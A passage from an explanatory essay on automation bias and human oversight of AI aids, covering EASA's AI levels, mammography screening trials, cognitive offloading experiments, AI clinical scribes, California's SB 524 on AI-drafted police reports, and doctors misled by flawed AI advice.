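| Level | What the AI does | A possible example |
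|---|---|---|
| 0: non-decisional information automation | Collects and analyses information without direct contact with the user or any link to a decision | Software sorts icing data from past flights in the background |
| 1: augmentation and assistance | Supports a person in gathering information, analysing it or deciding | A display tells the pilot where the ice is, or recommends a response |
| 2: cooperation or collaboration | Takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight | The system responds to the ice while the pilot supervises |
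| 3: advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | An aircraft with nobody aboard deals with the ice itself |

EASA is still developing the guidance. In June 2026 it released for comment a new version of its concept paper that adds Level 3 to the earlier material on Levels 1 and 2. A separate proposal from November 2025 contains detailed specifications, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* described it as preparation for Levels 1 and 2.

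EASA's main division, between Levels 1 and 2, depends on who makes the decision. Onnasch and colleagues drew the line earlier, where the machine begins to propose a decision. Both icing aids would be Level 1, although the pilots coped worse with errors from the one that gave advice. EASA does recognise this difference within Level 1, which the 2024 version of its concept paper divides into 1A (human augmentation) and 1B (human cognitive assistance in decision-making and action selection).

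EASA's division works well for deciding who formally holds the decision, since the pilot decides throughout Level 1. It is less useful for judging how well the pilot can still catch a mistake. EASA's test for software tools used by aviation organisations suits that purpose better. Whatever the supplier calls it, a tool may need no special approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does need approval if people rely on the output for safety without such a check.

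### One insurance claim, two summaries

Language models make the line between analysis and action harder to find. A bar chart has a fixed form, but a written summary needs an order, an emphasis and a choice of verbs, and any of these can favour one decision. Suppose that a model summarises a claim for a reviewer, who must either pay it or send it to the fraud team. The model might write:

> The claimant reported a burst pipe on 24 March, only three weeks after the policy began on 3 March. The plumber's invoice is dated 22 March, two days before the leak. The plumber now says this was a typing error. The claimant made a claim for storm damage in 2021 and received the full amount. A neighbour says water came through her ceiling on 24 March.

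From the same file, it might also write:

> On 24 March, water from a burst pipe came through the ceiling of the neighbour below, who confirms the date. The plumber has explained that the date on the invoice, 22 March, was a typing error. The claimant's only earlier claim, for storm damage in 2021, was paid in full. The policy began on 3 March.

Both summaries contain the same events and dates, and neither recommends anything. Yet a reviewer will probably think of the fraud team after reading the first and pay after reading the second. "Now says" makes the plumber sound evasive, while "has explained" makes the matter seem settled. The neighbour's report comes last in one version and first in the other.

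Both summaries fall under analysis, one of the four stages, and EASA's scheme would put a similar tool in aviation at Level 1. In practice, either summary could largely determine which action the reviewer selects. A radar display that labels a contact "hostile" has the same effect, so the problem predates language models. But that label is one visible word that a designer chose in advance, whereas a model writes new text for every claim, and a reviewer who sees only one version cannot tell how another would have read.

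Operators may also be less suspicious of a summary than of a recommendation. In the experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues, clinicians worried less about the organised findings than about the advice, and one surgical resident expected the findings to be "pretty objective". Another resident pointed out that such a display could emphasise the wrong information. The display had fixed fields, so the experiment does not show how strongly the wording of a written summary sways readers.

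An insurer could test whether its claim summaries act as recommendations by giving some reviewers only the summary and others the whole file, then asking both groups what they would do. If the reviewers with the file disagree about a claim, while nearly all of those with the summary want to send it to the fraud team, the summary is acting as a recommendation. The insurer should then treat it as one, even if the supplier describes the product as a tool for saving reading time.

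## What do operators miss when a machine directs their attention?

Both summaries of the burst-pipe claim contained every date the reviewer needed. With a longer file, the software would have to leave some facts out, and the reviewer would then depend on it for which facts she noticed as well as how she interpreted them. Any operator who lets a machine do part of the monitoring depends on it in the same way. The operator's chance of noticing the machine's mistakes varies with whether it senses things for the operator, highlights things the operator can already see, or filters what reaches the operator.

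### Sensing, highlighting and filtering

Some machines detect signals that people can't, such as the aircraft transponder replies that the crew of the Vincennes could detect only with a receiver. When such a sensor is wrong, the operator has to compare its reading with another instrument or with what else she knows, because she can't observe the signal herself. If she has nothing to compare it with, she has the same excuse as the night doctor who had no way to see the blood results.

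Highlighting, such as a red circle on an X-ray, marks part of a scene that the operator can see in full. Because she can see the whole image, she can catch the system marking the wrong spot or missing something elsewhere. But the circle draws her eye, so she may spend less time on the rest of the image.

A filter determines which cases reach the operator. If it wrongly flags a valid insurance claim, the reviewer sees the claim and can clear it, but she never sees a fraudulent claim that it fails to flag. Ranking hides less because every case still reaches the operator, but some come last or have a low score that makes them look routine.

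### Reliance and compliance

Reliance is how an operator responds when a machine gives no alarm, and compliance is how the operator responds when it does. A nurse who doesn't check a patient because no alarm has sounded is relying on the monitor, and if she hurries over when it sounds, she is complying with it. Too much reliance produces omission errors and too much compliance produces commission errors, so an operator can be prone to one kind of error and not the other.

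An alarm or a silence from an aid should change an operator's judgment, and signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a faint signal from noise, gives the amount. Suppose one case in 100 has a problem, and an aid raises the alarm for 90% of the cases with a problem and 5% of those without. After an alarm, the chance of a problem rises from 1% to about 15%. After a silence, it falls to about 0.1%. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) uses a formula in which the strength of evidence an operator should require before reporting a problem is proportional to the odds against a problem. In this example, the operator can accept evidence 18 times weaker after an alarm than without the aid, and needs evidence 9.5 times stronger after a silence.

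A perfectly rational operator will therefore dismiss some faint signs when the alarm stays silent, even though she would have acted on them if she had been working alone. Some omission errors will happen even when an operator uses a good aid properly. But the formula assumes that she still looks at the case and only requires stronger evidence before acting. She can then tell a patient's family what she saw and why she thought it harmless. If she has stopped looking, she can tell them only that the alarm did not sound.

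### Students with a monitoring aid

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both kinds of error in 80 students. Each student flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had a monitoring aid, which announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

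| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which it gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The two middle rows follow from Skitka's averages. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also made an average of 3.92 of six possible commission errors, in which they followed a wrong instruction from the aid, and nearly a quarter made all six. Students without the aid received no instructions, so they could not make this kind of error.

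Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses than those without it when the aid was right, and about six fewer when it was wrong. At those rates, the aid would have had to be wrong on one event in five before students did better alone, though they would presumably have trusted a worse aid less. On average, the students with the aid underestimated its reliability, so blind faith doesn't explain their errors. The aid also didn't free their attention for other work, since they followed the target with the joystick no better than the students without it.

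The missed events are better evidence about attention than the wrong instructions students followed. The aid also recommended actions, so a student who followed a wrong instruction might have ignored the gauge or might have seen it and deferred to the aid. The aid gave no instruction for unannounced events, so a student who missed one had probably not been watching.

A second experiment tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some were told only that they could check the aid's instructions, some were told that they must, and some were taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Only the lesson about errors reduced commission errors, from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. Neither the remedies nor a second person reduced omission errors, although the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication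 problems to work on. "Verify" probably didn't reduce omissions because it appeared only when the aid had announced something.

### Mammograms in Sweden

A much larger trial with experts found a clear benefit. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard reading or AI-supported reading.

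In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe software that gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots on examinations that scored 8 or higher. The radiologists could see the score throughout, but they read the images without the marks before switching the marks on.

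In the screening reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), an AI ranked every examination by risk and highlighted parts of some. A radiologist still looked at every examination and decided whether to call the woman back for more tests. Radiologists were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 38.9% of this group. With AI, the number of readings fell by 44%.

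The final results are in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. Another 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening, or within two years. Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Women without cancer were no more likely to be called back when radiologists used AI.

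Most of the improvement came from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, since only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, a difference that could be chance. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, with the true difference plausibly anywhere from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The researchers showed, as they had intended, that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%. They did not show that AI lowers it, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases".

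Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone, but these are unlikely to explain the whole gain. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours, and that the AI group had no more of the least dangerous early type. A radiologist consulted for Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) pointed out that the trial covered one country, one AI system and fairly experienced readers. Results from elsewhere agree, at least on detection. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that more cancers were found per 1,000 women with AI in both Denmark (8.2 against 7.0) and Germany (6.7 against 5.7).

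### Why both results can be true

The students with an aid also did better overall. Their errors stand out because Skitka knew when the aid had failed and could count those events separately. The Swedish trial counted all the women together, and nobody planted wrong scores among the images, though researchers have done so in a laboratory experiment. If a radiologist dismissed a faint shadow because the score was 2, and would have recalled the woman without the score, her cancer is just counted among the 82. The trial shows that such losses did not outweigh the gains, but it can't show how many there were.

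Lång and colleagues took the unchanged number of false alarms as a sign that the AI had not introduced a harmful automation bias. That is good evidence about compliance, because radiologists who accepted every mark would have recalled more healthy women, but it is no evidence about reliance, which would show up as missed cancers. The later figures on interval cancers test reliance better, and the total is reassuring. The AI could still have changed which cancers radiologists missed. Radiologists with AI found fewer lobular cancers (31 against 40), a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram, although this too may be chance.

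The AI also had more room to help, because pairs of radiologists without it missed about a quarter of the cancers, whereas students without an aid failed to respond to only 3% of the six events that the aid left out. The radiologists' procedure also made them search first, while the students had to follow a moving target at the same time and could rely on the aid to monitor the gauges.

The trial's designers hoped to make use of the bias. They expected radiologists who knew the score to be less ready to act on low-risk images, which would prevent false alarms, and readier to act on high-risk ones. Under signal detection theory, the threshold should shift this way. In the first 80,000 women, one examination in 14 with a score of 10 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in 5,000 with scores of 1 to 7. But Lång and colleagues warned that radiologists may come to rely on AI too much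 once it has a record of being safe.

### What happens to the unmarked part of the picture

Laboratory experiments can show what the trial could not, because the experimenters know where every cancer is. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, asked students to search mammograms, one in ten of which had a cancer pasted in. When there was a cancer, a red box surrounded it 60% of the time, appeared somewhere else 20% of the time, and was absent 20% of the time. The students missed the fewest cancers when the box was right and the most when there was no box.

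A misplaced box seemed to do less harm than a missing one, but the scoring probably understated the harm from misplaced boxes. The students answered only "present" or "absent", so someone who mistook the wrong spot for a cancer still got credit for finding the real one. Eye-tracking evidence also suggests that a missing mark is more dangerous than a wrong one. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported on a study by Taib and colleagues, in which radiologists coped fairly well with false alarms, and warned that a wrongly "clean" AI result can suppress the normal search.

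The students missed fewer cancers when the boxes appeared only after they had searched and given a first answer than when the boxes were there from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. The Swedish radiologists worked in the same order. When the students could choose whether to see the boxes, they asked for them in only 34% of cases. They missed 32% of the cancers, against 26% when the boxes appeared automatically, but raised far fewer false alarms.

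Operators who search an image before seeing the machine's marks may still not search it fully. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, in which people who knew that marks would follow looked at less of the image than people who had no aid. They may have relied on the marks to catch what they missed. One way to prevent this is to keep the AI's result from the radiologists altogether. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which two radiologists read each image without seeing the AI's result, and any image with a high enough score went to a joint discussion even if both had passed it. The AI can then add cases for people to look at closely, but a low score can't reassure the radiologists as they read, because they don't see it. The disadvantage is that two radiologists must still read every image.

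Ranking images by risk can itself make radiologists miss cancers, because people are bad at finding rare things. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in the ordinary work. An AI that sorts images by risk makes cancers even rarer in the low-risk pile. If it puts a cancer there by mistake, the radiologist sees that image with a reassuring score and after thousands of normal ones, which makes the cancer easier to miss.

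### Conditions for handing over attention

The first condition is access to the raw data, such as the whole mammogram, the original invoice or a second instrument. But the students had accurate gauges on the same screen and still followed the aid, so access alone is not enough. The operator also needs time to examine the data, and preferably a procedure that has her do so before the machine's marks appear.

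An operator who relies on a filter needs to know what it removed. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims a month, and its software scores them for risk, pays 9,000 without review and sends 1,000 to a reviewer. A record of the 9,000, with the reason for each payment, would let the reviewer or an auditor check a sample. If nine of those claims were fraudulent, a random check of 200 would find none of them 82% of the time. A 95% chance of finding at least one would require checking about 2,550. A small sample that turns up nothing is weak evidence that the filter is working. Checking extra claims just below the cut-off for review should find more fraud for the same effort if the scores are reasonably accurate, but it won't reveal frauds that the software scores as perfectly safe.

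Operators also need to know the limits of the machine's coverage, and a general accuracy figure does not make these clear. In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024) told some of their 645 participants how often the red box would find the cancer. This did not reduce misses, and with the two less accurate systems it increased false alarms. The experiment did not test statements about specific limits, but one such as "This software does not read handwritten invoices" seems more likely to help than a figure such as 67%, because it shows operators where to look.

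Operators also need to know what the absence of a mark means. In the Swedish trial, the software showed no marks on images that scored below 8, because the researchers did not want too many marks to distract the readers. If an image with a score of 9 was unmarked, the software had found no suspicious spots above the display threshold, but an image with a score of 5 would have had no marks in any case. The trial dealt better with failures. When the software could not produce a score, as happened with 368 examinations, two radiologists read the images in the usual way.

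Finally, someone has to answer for the filter, because every cut-off gives up some cases in return for less work. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports on a sample that included 949 cancers radiologists had found at screening. Discarding every examination with the lowest AI score would have removed a fifth of the reading and missed three of those cancers. A rule like the Swedish one, which gives an examination a second reader only if it scores 10, would have left 69 of the cancers with a single reader. For 21 of those 69, only one of the two radiologists had picked out the cancer, so a single reader might well have missed some.

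The radiologist on duty can explain how she read an image, but not why no one else read it. The person who set the cut-off for second readings can explain that, if they know how many cancers the rule was expected to miss and how many it has missed since. The hospital should therefore record that person's name with the cut-off, give them the figures on later diagnoses, and authorize them to change the cut-off. Otherwise, a patient whose cancer was missed after a single reading will get her explanation from the radiologist on duty, who had no say in whether anyone else read the image.

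## What changes when a machine does the remembering?

An operator may have to remember a warning sign for ten minutes, or for a year, before it matters. Machines can help in four ways, and a doctor in intensive care might use all of them in one shift. A monitor stores recent readings and plots them as a trend, so she can see that a patient's blood pressure has been falling since noon. A reminder prompts her to repeat a blood test at six. A record preserves what she and the family agreed that morning. A search tool retrieves past cases, such as patients with the same unusual combination of symptoms.

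Each kind of help fails differently. If the trend display breaks, the doctor can see the fault and start writing readings down. If a reminder never appears, nothing on the screen shows that it is missing. A wrong record can mislead her colleagues for years. A search tool's results depend on how it measures similarity, and it may return patients of the same age and diagnosis who differ in the one respect that matters.

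### What people stop keeping in their heads

In *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert asked what leads people to offload a mental task and how doing so affects their thinking afterwards. According to research summarised in *Get the unbalance right* (2026), people offload more when a task is hard and when they doubt their own memory, and they often offload more than they need to.

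Offloading usually helps with the task at hand but weakens memory for it afterwards. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (2021), people copied patterns faster when they relied less on memory but did worse on a later surprise memory test. Telling people beforehand that they would be tested made up for part of the loss.

When people use reminders, they have to remember to act as well as remember a fact. In *Let it go*, Dupre and Ball (2026) gave 320 students pairs of words such as DUNE and MANOR. The students then sorted strings of letters into words and non-words, and whenever DUNE came up they had to press the space bar and type MANOR. Some students had reminders at the top of the screen showing the pairs, and got used to them in a first session. Before the second session, the researchers told these students that reminders were either certain or 50% likely to appear, and then withheld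 them from about half of the students.

| What students expected in the second session | Share of checks at which they were thinking about the word pairs while waiting | Correct responses if reminders appeared | Correct responses if they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminders | about 40% | – | 24% and 29% (two groups) |
| A 50% chance of reminders | about 31% | 75% | 21% |
| Certain reminders | about 15% | 76% | 15% |

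Students who could count on the reminders mostly stopped thinking about the word pairs and concentrated on the main task. When the reminders didn't come, they seemed to do worse than students who had never expected any. Dupre and Ball call that difference only suggestive, and the 24% in the other no-reminder group makes it look weaker still. The evidence that people stop rehearsing is much stronger. Students with reminders also had to learn to stop, since in the first session they thought about the word pairs as often as everyone else. An operator probably also keeps rehearsing what a new system is supposed to remember for her, and stops once it has worked for a while.

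A wrong record can be worse than a missing reminder because it can change the person's own memory. In *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation*, Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019) had students type lists of about 20 spoken words into a computer file, count backwards for 30 seconds, and then use the file to write the words out. While the students were counting after the fourth list, a researcher secretly added a word to the file. In the first two experiments, all 112 students wrote the added word down, although 19 of the 72 in the first experiment put the chance that they had heard it at zero. When the researchers told students that a word might have been added, only 28% of those whose added word was in the middle of the list could pick it out.

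In the second experiment, 40 students also took a surprise test without the file. They said 60% of the time that the added word had been on the spoken list, compared with 66% for words they had really heard and 2.5% for new ones. They had just copied the added word by hand, so it would naturally seem familiar. But they could not distinguish what they had heard from what they had only read, as a witness must.

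### A display for air-defence crews

After the Vincennes shootdown, the US Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). The programme produced a display meant to take over much of the remembering while leaving the decision with the ship's officers.

The researchers first watched experienced officers work through simulated missions with existing equipment. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) lists the officers' memory errors. Officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered a descending aircraft as climbing, attributed one aircraft's past behaviour to another, and lost track of which aircraft their own ship had already acted against. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) gives an example of how this happens.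 An officer sees contact 7022 at 14,000 feet, looks at three or four other contacts, and a minute later finds 7022 at 10,000. Unless he remembers the first figure, he can't tell that the aircraft is diving.

The prototype offered all four kinds of memory help:

- **Recent readings:** A graph plotted the selected aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship, including its earlier path.
- **Reminders:** A row of bars showed the earliest and latest point at which each planned action, such as a warning, would be useful. Colours separated the actions the crew had taken from those still to come.
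- **Records:** The officer could open a list of past alerts about each aircraft.
- **Past cases:** A panel compared the aircraft's readings with values typical of threats and of harmless aircraft.

Officers disliked the panel of typical values and did not use it as intended, so the designers dropped it from the next version. This is a little surprising, because an earlier analysis of real incidents had found that officers make about 87% of their judgments about a situation by matching it to something familiar. Perhaps the graph worked better for them because they could see the flight path and do the matching themselves.

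Another panel dealt with the habit of sticking to a first impression. For the selected aircraft, it listed the evidence for and against the system's current assessment, what was still unknown, and what an officer would have to assume to accept it. To treat an aircraft as a threat, for example, he might have to assume it carried a weapon, and he could then send a friendly aircraft to check.

In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison distinguish command displays, which tell the user what to do without giving reasons, from status displays, which show what is known about the situation. The team built mainly status displays and let officers call up the raw data on any contact. But the system also labelled aircraft as threats or non-threats, ranked them and prompted actions, so it did not fully separate the two kinds of display. Officers who tried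 it asked to be able to override the labels and rankings.

Eight expert teams then tested an early version of the display, each running two scenarios with it and two without. With the display, they identified more of the critical aircraft early and midway through a scenario, but there was no difference by the end. They were more likely to take defensive actions in time against imminent threats, but they did not issue more warnings or point their radar at more aircraft, either of which could have provoked someone. They also spent less time asking each other for basic data such as speed and altitude.

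These are good results for officers with very little practice on the display. But the teams used all the panels together, so the results don't show how much the altitude history contributed. The evidence that the display helps crews avoid shooting at friendly or neutral aircraft comes from the officers' own ratings. Morrison and colleagues also report no trial in which the display lost a track or attached a history to the wrong aircraft. The experiments on offloading suggest that officers would need the memories they had stopped keeping when such a failure occurred.

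### Notes that a doctor signs but did not write

The TADMUS display stored readings from sensors. When a language model writes a record, it also determines what is included and how it is phrased. Many clinics now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note for the clinician to correct and sign.

In the summer of 2024, doctors at the University of California, Davis checked 356 AI-generated drafts of notes on their own patients. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report that 18% of the drafts left out something the doctor would have included, and 11.5% contained something nobody had said. Another 9.3% misused something that had been said, as when a draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. About one draft in 20 had an error that the doctor thought could do serious harm if left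 uncorrected. The doctors usually checked the drafts a few hours after the visit, so the study could not count anything that the draft had omitted and the doctor had forgotten.

The tools have probably improved since 2024, but they still make errors. In *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026), a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who use such tools, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation.

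Doctors and AI systems both leave things out of notes, but a doctor writing from memory is unlikely to record a procedure that nobody performed. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025) found omissions in six of 50 AI drafts. When six doctors wrote notes on those six cases by hand, they left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes. One of the 50 drafts also described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six doctors deleted this, and the least experienced one signed the note with it still there.

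Clinicians correct a great deal in AI-drafted notes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes that clinicians had edited. Of the edited passages, 40% involved a change to a test, procedure or order, 30% a symptom, 27% a medication and 26% a diagnosis. Some clinicians also made the draft less certain, for example by changing "due to" to "likely due to". But Guo and colleagues did not check whether the final notes were right, so their figures don't measure how much clinicians missed.

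At Davis, doctors left about 15% of drafts unchanged. This alone doesn't suggest carelessness, because two thirds of the drafts they assessed had no fault. The variation between doctors is more worrying. One changed an average of 2% of the words, and another changed 69%. Specialty and writing style explain some of that difference, but some doctors probably also read more closely than others.

The strangest errors are the easiest to catch. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) describes a Dutch-language scribe that turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into the Dutch word for plant care. Few doctors would overlook that. A mistaken instruction to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, looks normal, and one of the Davis doctors gave that error the highest rating for danger. An omission is even harder to spot, because the doctor has to compare the draft with her own memory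 of the conversation. If she has come to trust the scribe, she may have made less effort to remember it.

Sometimes the doctor has no memory to compare with the note. In the simulated consultations of *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), two scribes copied 11 and 12 of an interpreter's 20 errors into the note. Ten of the 20 were errors in relaying the patient's words, and the scribes copied eight and ten of those. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language can't correct these errors, however carefully she reads the note.

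### Police reports and California's SB 524

Police officers have also begun to sign reports drafted by software. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) describes software that drafts a report from the audio of an officer's body-worn camera for the officer to review and finalise. Prosecutors may rely on the report when deciding on charges, and the officer may reread it months later before giving evidence.

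California's *Penal Code section 13663*, which the governor signed as Senate Bill 524 in October 2025, requires every police agency to have a policy for reports written wholly or partly by AI. Such a report must name each AI program used and prominently display the notice "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence," either on each page or in the body of the text. The officer who prepared the report must sign it to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct.

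For as long as the agency keeps the official report, it must also keep the first draft and an audit trail. The law defines the first draft as the initial document produced solely by AI. The audit trail must identify both the person who used the AI and any video or audio used to create the report. Only the signed report counts as the officer's statement.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that supported the bill, values the first draft because judges and defence lawyers can compare it with the final report to see which parts the officer wrote. The comparison is less useful for sentences the officer left unchanged, since the officer may have remembered the event that way, checked the footage, or had no objection. The law doesn't require anyone to keep a record of what the officer remembered before reading the draft.

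This gap matters because the draft may alter the memory that the officer is attesting to. Suppose that during an arrest someone shouts "he's reaching", and the software writes that the man reached towards his waistband. The officer was looking at the man's face. Risko and colleagues suggest three reasons she might accept the sentence anyway. She may have stored the scene poorly because the camera was recording it, which makes a discrepancy hard to notice. She expects to have forgotten some details, so not remembering the hand doesn't alarm her. She also believes the recording system is reliable. Eight months later in court, she may sincerely remember seeing him reach.

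The students in that research had to remember unrelated words for a few minutes, and an arrest is far more memorable than a word list. But a plausible sentence in a coherent story should be easier to accept than a random word. An agency could reduce the risk by having officers write a few lines from memory before they open the draft, and keeping those lines with the draft. An officer's memory may also be wrong, but a court could then compare her account, the draft and the footage.

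### Did the operator know what only the system stored?

Some philosophers would count certain records as part of a person's memory. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued for this in *The Extended Mind* (1998) with the example of two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries and goes there too. Most people would say Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers concluded that Otto also believed it before he looked, because the notebook does for him what Inga's memory does for her. They argued more generally that if a process would count as thinking when it happens inside the head, it should also count when it happens outside.

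Clark and Chalmers treat the entries in Otto's notebook as beliefs, unlike the contents of his local library, because he consults the notebook constantly, can do so easily and automatically trusts what he finds. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, although they were unsure whether this condition was necessary.

The main objection comes from the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, who say the argument confuses being connected to a mind with being part of one. Otto has to find the page and read it, so on their view he believes only that the address is in the notebook until he does. Clark has replied that a single neuron doesn't think either, and that what matters is the part something plays in the whole system.

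For accountability, the condition that the operator trusts the record automatically is a bigger problem than the question of where the mind is located. An operator who trusts a record as Otto trusts his notebook is less likely to notice that it is wrong. Other people can also write in a hospital's records, and a doctor has never seen most of what they contain, let alone accepted it. So even if Clark and Chalmers are right about Otto, little of a hospital database would count as part of any one doctor's memory.

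An inquiry doesn't have to settle the metaphysics, but it should distinguish what an operator knew from what she could have found out, because ignoring a known danger is worse than failing to look for one. Suppose a patient tells a doctor in March about an allergy to penicillin, and the doctor types it into the record. In June she prescribes penicillin, although the prescribing screen displays the allergy. It seems fair to say that she knew about the allergy, even if she had forgotten the conversation. She had understood and accepted the entry, it was still correct, it was in front of her when she needed it, and its relevance was obvious.

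If any of these conditions is missing, the verdict changes. If a colleague made the entry and the doctor didn't look at the screen, she should have known but didn't. If the only mention is in a scanned letter among hundreds of pages and the patient is in shock, she didn't know and couldn't reasonably have found out. If a software update deleted her entry, whoever maintains the record is more accountable than she is.

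AI drafts add two cases. In one, the scribe correctly includes the allergy and the doctor signs the note without reading it. Her signature makes her answerable for the note, but she still doesn't know about the allergy if she missed it when the patient mentioned it, perhaps because she was on the telephone. In the other, she hears about the allergy and understands it, but the scribe leaves it out. By June she has forgotten it, and it isn't in the record. The fair questions are then whether she read the draft before signing it in March and how much time the clinic gave her to do so.

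## Can operators catch wrong advice, and what helps them?

A doctor can check a scribe's draft against the conversation she has just had, but she can check a machine's diagnosis only by assessing the same evidence herself. The hospital may have bought the machine because its diagnoses are more accurate than hers.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed how strongly wrong advice can sway specialists. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious each one looked. With each image they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

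| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made hardly any difference when the suggestions were right. More experienced radiologists did better when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced got more than half of those ratings wrong. The danger is probably smaller in a clinic, because a product in use would make far fewer than 12 errors in 40, and no patient depended on the answers in the study.

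### Doctors with training in AI

One response to wrong advice is to teach doctors how AI goes wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

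Doctors offered flawed ChatGPT advice in half their cases averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for doctors offered only sound advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. Their scores probably fell further on the cases with flawed advice than these averages suggest, because the averages include the cases with good advice. Using ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician reported that about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted it.

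Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the results do not show that it was useless. Untrained doctors might have done even worse.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any inaccurate information would mislead doctors in this way. Some evidence supports them. In an experiment Sánchez mentions, the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. The air-warfare officer on the Vincennes likewise passed on a false report of a descent because he trusted the people who made it. So the weakness is probably not specific to advice from machines. But a colleague's wrong hunch usually affects one patient, while a faulty tool can give the same bad advice about every similar patient in every hospital that uses it.

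### Learning from what happens to patients

Doctors often find out how their patients fared. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether this feedback helps them recognize a bad tool, in two online experiments with 105 and 118 doctors. Each doctor treated 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease. An AI had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

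The labels did not predict how well the drug worked. It was equally effective for both groups in the first experiment and had no effect on either in the second. At the end, the doctors rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
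| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients: share treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients: doctors' rating | 69.5 | 67.6 |
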